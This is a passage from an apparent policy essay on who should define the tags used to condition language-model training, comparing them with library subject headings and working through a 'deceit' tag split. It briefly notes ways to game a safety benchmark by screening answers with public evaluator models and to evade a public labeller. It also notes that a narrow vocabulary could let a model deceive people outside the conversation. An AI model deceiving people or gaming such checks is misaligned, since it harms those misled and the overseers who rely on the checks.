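Members of Congress who tried to keep the library heading "Illegal aliens" wanted elected officials to have a say over such headings. The same argument applies to AI, since legislators could bind every developer and voters could remove those legislators. Recent US policy already calls for AI systems that are free of ideological bias and pursue objective truth, so a tag for political viewpoint would be a likely target for officials.

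Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz's objection to interference by Congress also applies to tags, and the rapid adoption of "Gulf of America" gave critics another reason for concern. Political control of tags could have longer-lasting effects, because a model trained under one government's definitions might still be in use after the next government had changed them. Developers also sell the same model in many countries, whose governments could demand incompatible definitions.

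Legislators could regulate the procedure for changing tags and leave the definitions to others. They might require developers to publish proposed changes, accept comments for a minimum period and give reasons for every decision, including approvals. The "Lake America" case suggests that somebody would also need the power to enforce such a rule.

### The people a tag describes

Bailund and colleagues want libraries to give more weight to sources from the people a heading describes. Huang and colleagues cite a similar argument that the people an AI system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm.

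In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons's main suppliers had produced Hindi prompts partly by machine translation, with only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. MLCommons therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle wrote them with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers, but the definitions of the two hazards stayed the same.

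It is harder to decide who speaks for a group. Bullard's interviews showed that even a vocabulary designed for a group may not satisfy its members. Tags for conduct complicate the question further. The tag "deceit" describes liars, and few people would want liars to define it. But the tag also affects people whose honest writing the labeller mistakes for deceit, and people whom a model might deceive if the definition is too narrow.

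These groups could take part without agreeing on a spokesperson. A developer could ask many members of each group to label the same documents, then publish how often they disagreed with the labeller and with one another. This would give the groups real influence over the choice of labeller, where knowledge of a dialect or custom matters most, but less over whether the tag should exist.

### A choice of vocabularies

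Another answer is to let users choose. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. Earlier that year, it had released the Model Spec into the public domain so other developers can adapt it (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Libraries that use the Homosaurus already combine vocabularies.

A model could learn two tag vocabularies in one training run if its developer labelled every document twice and alternated between the two sets of tags. Each tag would then appear about half as often, so the model might learn rare tags less well. The two sets might also interfere with each other, as topic tags and web addresses did in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

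Letting users choose a vocabulary does not protect people outside the conversation. A swindler could pick the one with the narrowest definition of deceit, and the victims would have no say. Many other users would probably never change the default. A developer could reduce the risk to outsiders by applying a few hard rules to every vocabulary, as OpenAI does with the Model Spec, and offering a choice only for the rest. But someone would still have to write the hard rules and choose the default.

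### Tags that users never see

The dispute over "Illegal aliens" began when people saw the heading in a catalogue and objected to it. A model's users see only its answers, so unless the operator mentions the pinned tags, they may not know that the model has any and so have no reason to complain about them.

Even users who know about a tag have fewer ways around it than library readers have around a heading. A reader who dislikes a heading can ignore it and open the book, whose text is the same under any heading, but a pinned tag changes the text the model writes. Libraries can also replace a heading locally. An operator can rename a tag or stop pinning it, but cannot change which documents the model learned it from. Anyone who can download the model could train it further, though few users have the skill or the money.

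Library experience is therefore a better guide to how categories become biased than to how people will find out and object. In conditional training, the public can't notice and challenge biased tags, as library readers did, until the developer makes the tags visible.

Readable tags would help auditors and users, who could understand them easily, according to Rallio's 2023 proposal for LAION. Rallio argued that most developers, by contrast, kept their models' instructions and reward models secret, which he thought prevented serious debate about how models respond to sensitive topics. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.) Published rules such as the Model Spec have since met part of that complaint, but they describe what a developer intends rather than the tagged documents a model learns from.

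Auditors would need each tag's name and definition, the version of the labeller, samples of documents with and without the tag, and a record of which tags the operator pins. Names alone would not be enough because they can be misleading, as CTRL's "Opinion" code was.

Developers may have reasons to keep some of this private. MLCommons hides its evaluator models because a developer could otherwise use them to screen a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. Similarly, if the labeller for training data were public, people could rewrite deceitful web pages until it tagged them as honest. Developers could avoid this by giving auditors confidential access, and could still publish the definitions and most of the samples.

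Users also need the information while using the model. An operator could list the pinned tags beside the conversation, with a link to each definition. Without the definition, users might read "deceit forbidden" as a guarantee that the model never misleads anyone.

### Splitting a "deceit" tag

Suppose a model has one tag, "deceit", for both outright lies and statements that are true but misleading, such as a cereal advertisement that mentions the vitamins and leaves out the sugar. Some operators want to split it into "lying" and "misleading" so that a marketing assistant can avoid lies without losing ordinary sales language. Consumer groups object that this would let companies switch on misleading advertising. The procedure would depend on who controlled the vocabulary:

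| Who decides | Who could propose the split | Who could block it | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees | Internal reviewers | The developer |
| Standards body | Members of the body | A few members, if it needs consensus | Each developer that adopts the split |
| Government | Legislators or officials | Legislators, officials or courts | Developers, unless the state funds it |
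| People affected | Advertisers or consumer groups | Either side, if both have a veto | The developer |
| Users choosing a vocabulary | Anyone who publishes one | Nobody, though a developer could decline to train on it | Developers that offer it |
| Representative panel | Participants or organisers | One large opinion group | The organiser and the developer |

A panel that used Huang and colleagues' scoring might not reach a decision. If 80% of one group and 45% of the other favoured splitting the tag, the split would score 0.80 × 0.45, or 0.36. If everyone else preferred keeping the single tag, that option would score 0.20 × 0.55, or 0.11. Neither score is close to the 0.723 needed to pass, so the result would depend on the organisers' rule for when no option passes, which they would need to announce before the vote.

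Giving advertisers and consumer groups a veto each would also favour the existing tag. It would be better to require the developer to hear both and answer their arguments in public. Each side could submit examples it thought the proposed definitions would misclassify, and independent labellers could check whether they could apply the definitions consistently.

Anybody should be able to propose a split, because the people who notice a problem may not work for the developer. The developer runs the training, so it could still veto a split in practice. It should have to decide on each proposal by a fixed date and publish its reasons for any veto. Otherwise it could leave a proposal undecided, as the Library of Congress did for years with "Illegal aliens".

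The developer is the natural party to pay for relabelling, which would cost much less than retraining the model. Suppose the corpus has 10 trillion tokens and 2% of them carry the "deceit" tag. By the rule of thumb used earlier, relabelling that 2% with a 4-billion-parameter labeller would take less than 0.03% of the computing needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus. If the old labeller had missed many misleading texts, the whole corpus would need relabelling, which would take about 1.3%. Rallio pointed out that developers can reuse existing labels, so several of them could share this expense, though each would still have to pay to retrain its own model.

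Consumer groups and academic researchers could not easily afford to prepare test examples and review thousands of labels. If the developer paid them directly, people might doubt their independence. A standards body could instead collect a fee from all developers and distribute it to these groups, which would also stop a single company from choosing its own reviewers.

Models already in use would keep the single tag. If an operator asked one of them to forbid "lying", the safest response would be to forbid all of "deceit" and explain why. When that operator moved to a new model, the software should apply the old setting to both new tags. Otherwise an operator that had forbidden "deceit" might begin to produce misleading text without choosing to.

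The developer would also need to say which version of the vocabulary each model uses. MLCommons requires companies that publish results from a withdrawn version of AILuminate to call those results "obsolete", and a developer could put a similar notice on models with the old tag. It could retire the old models it hosts after a set period, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.
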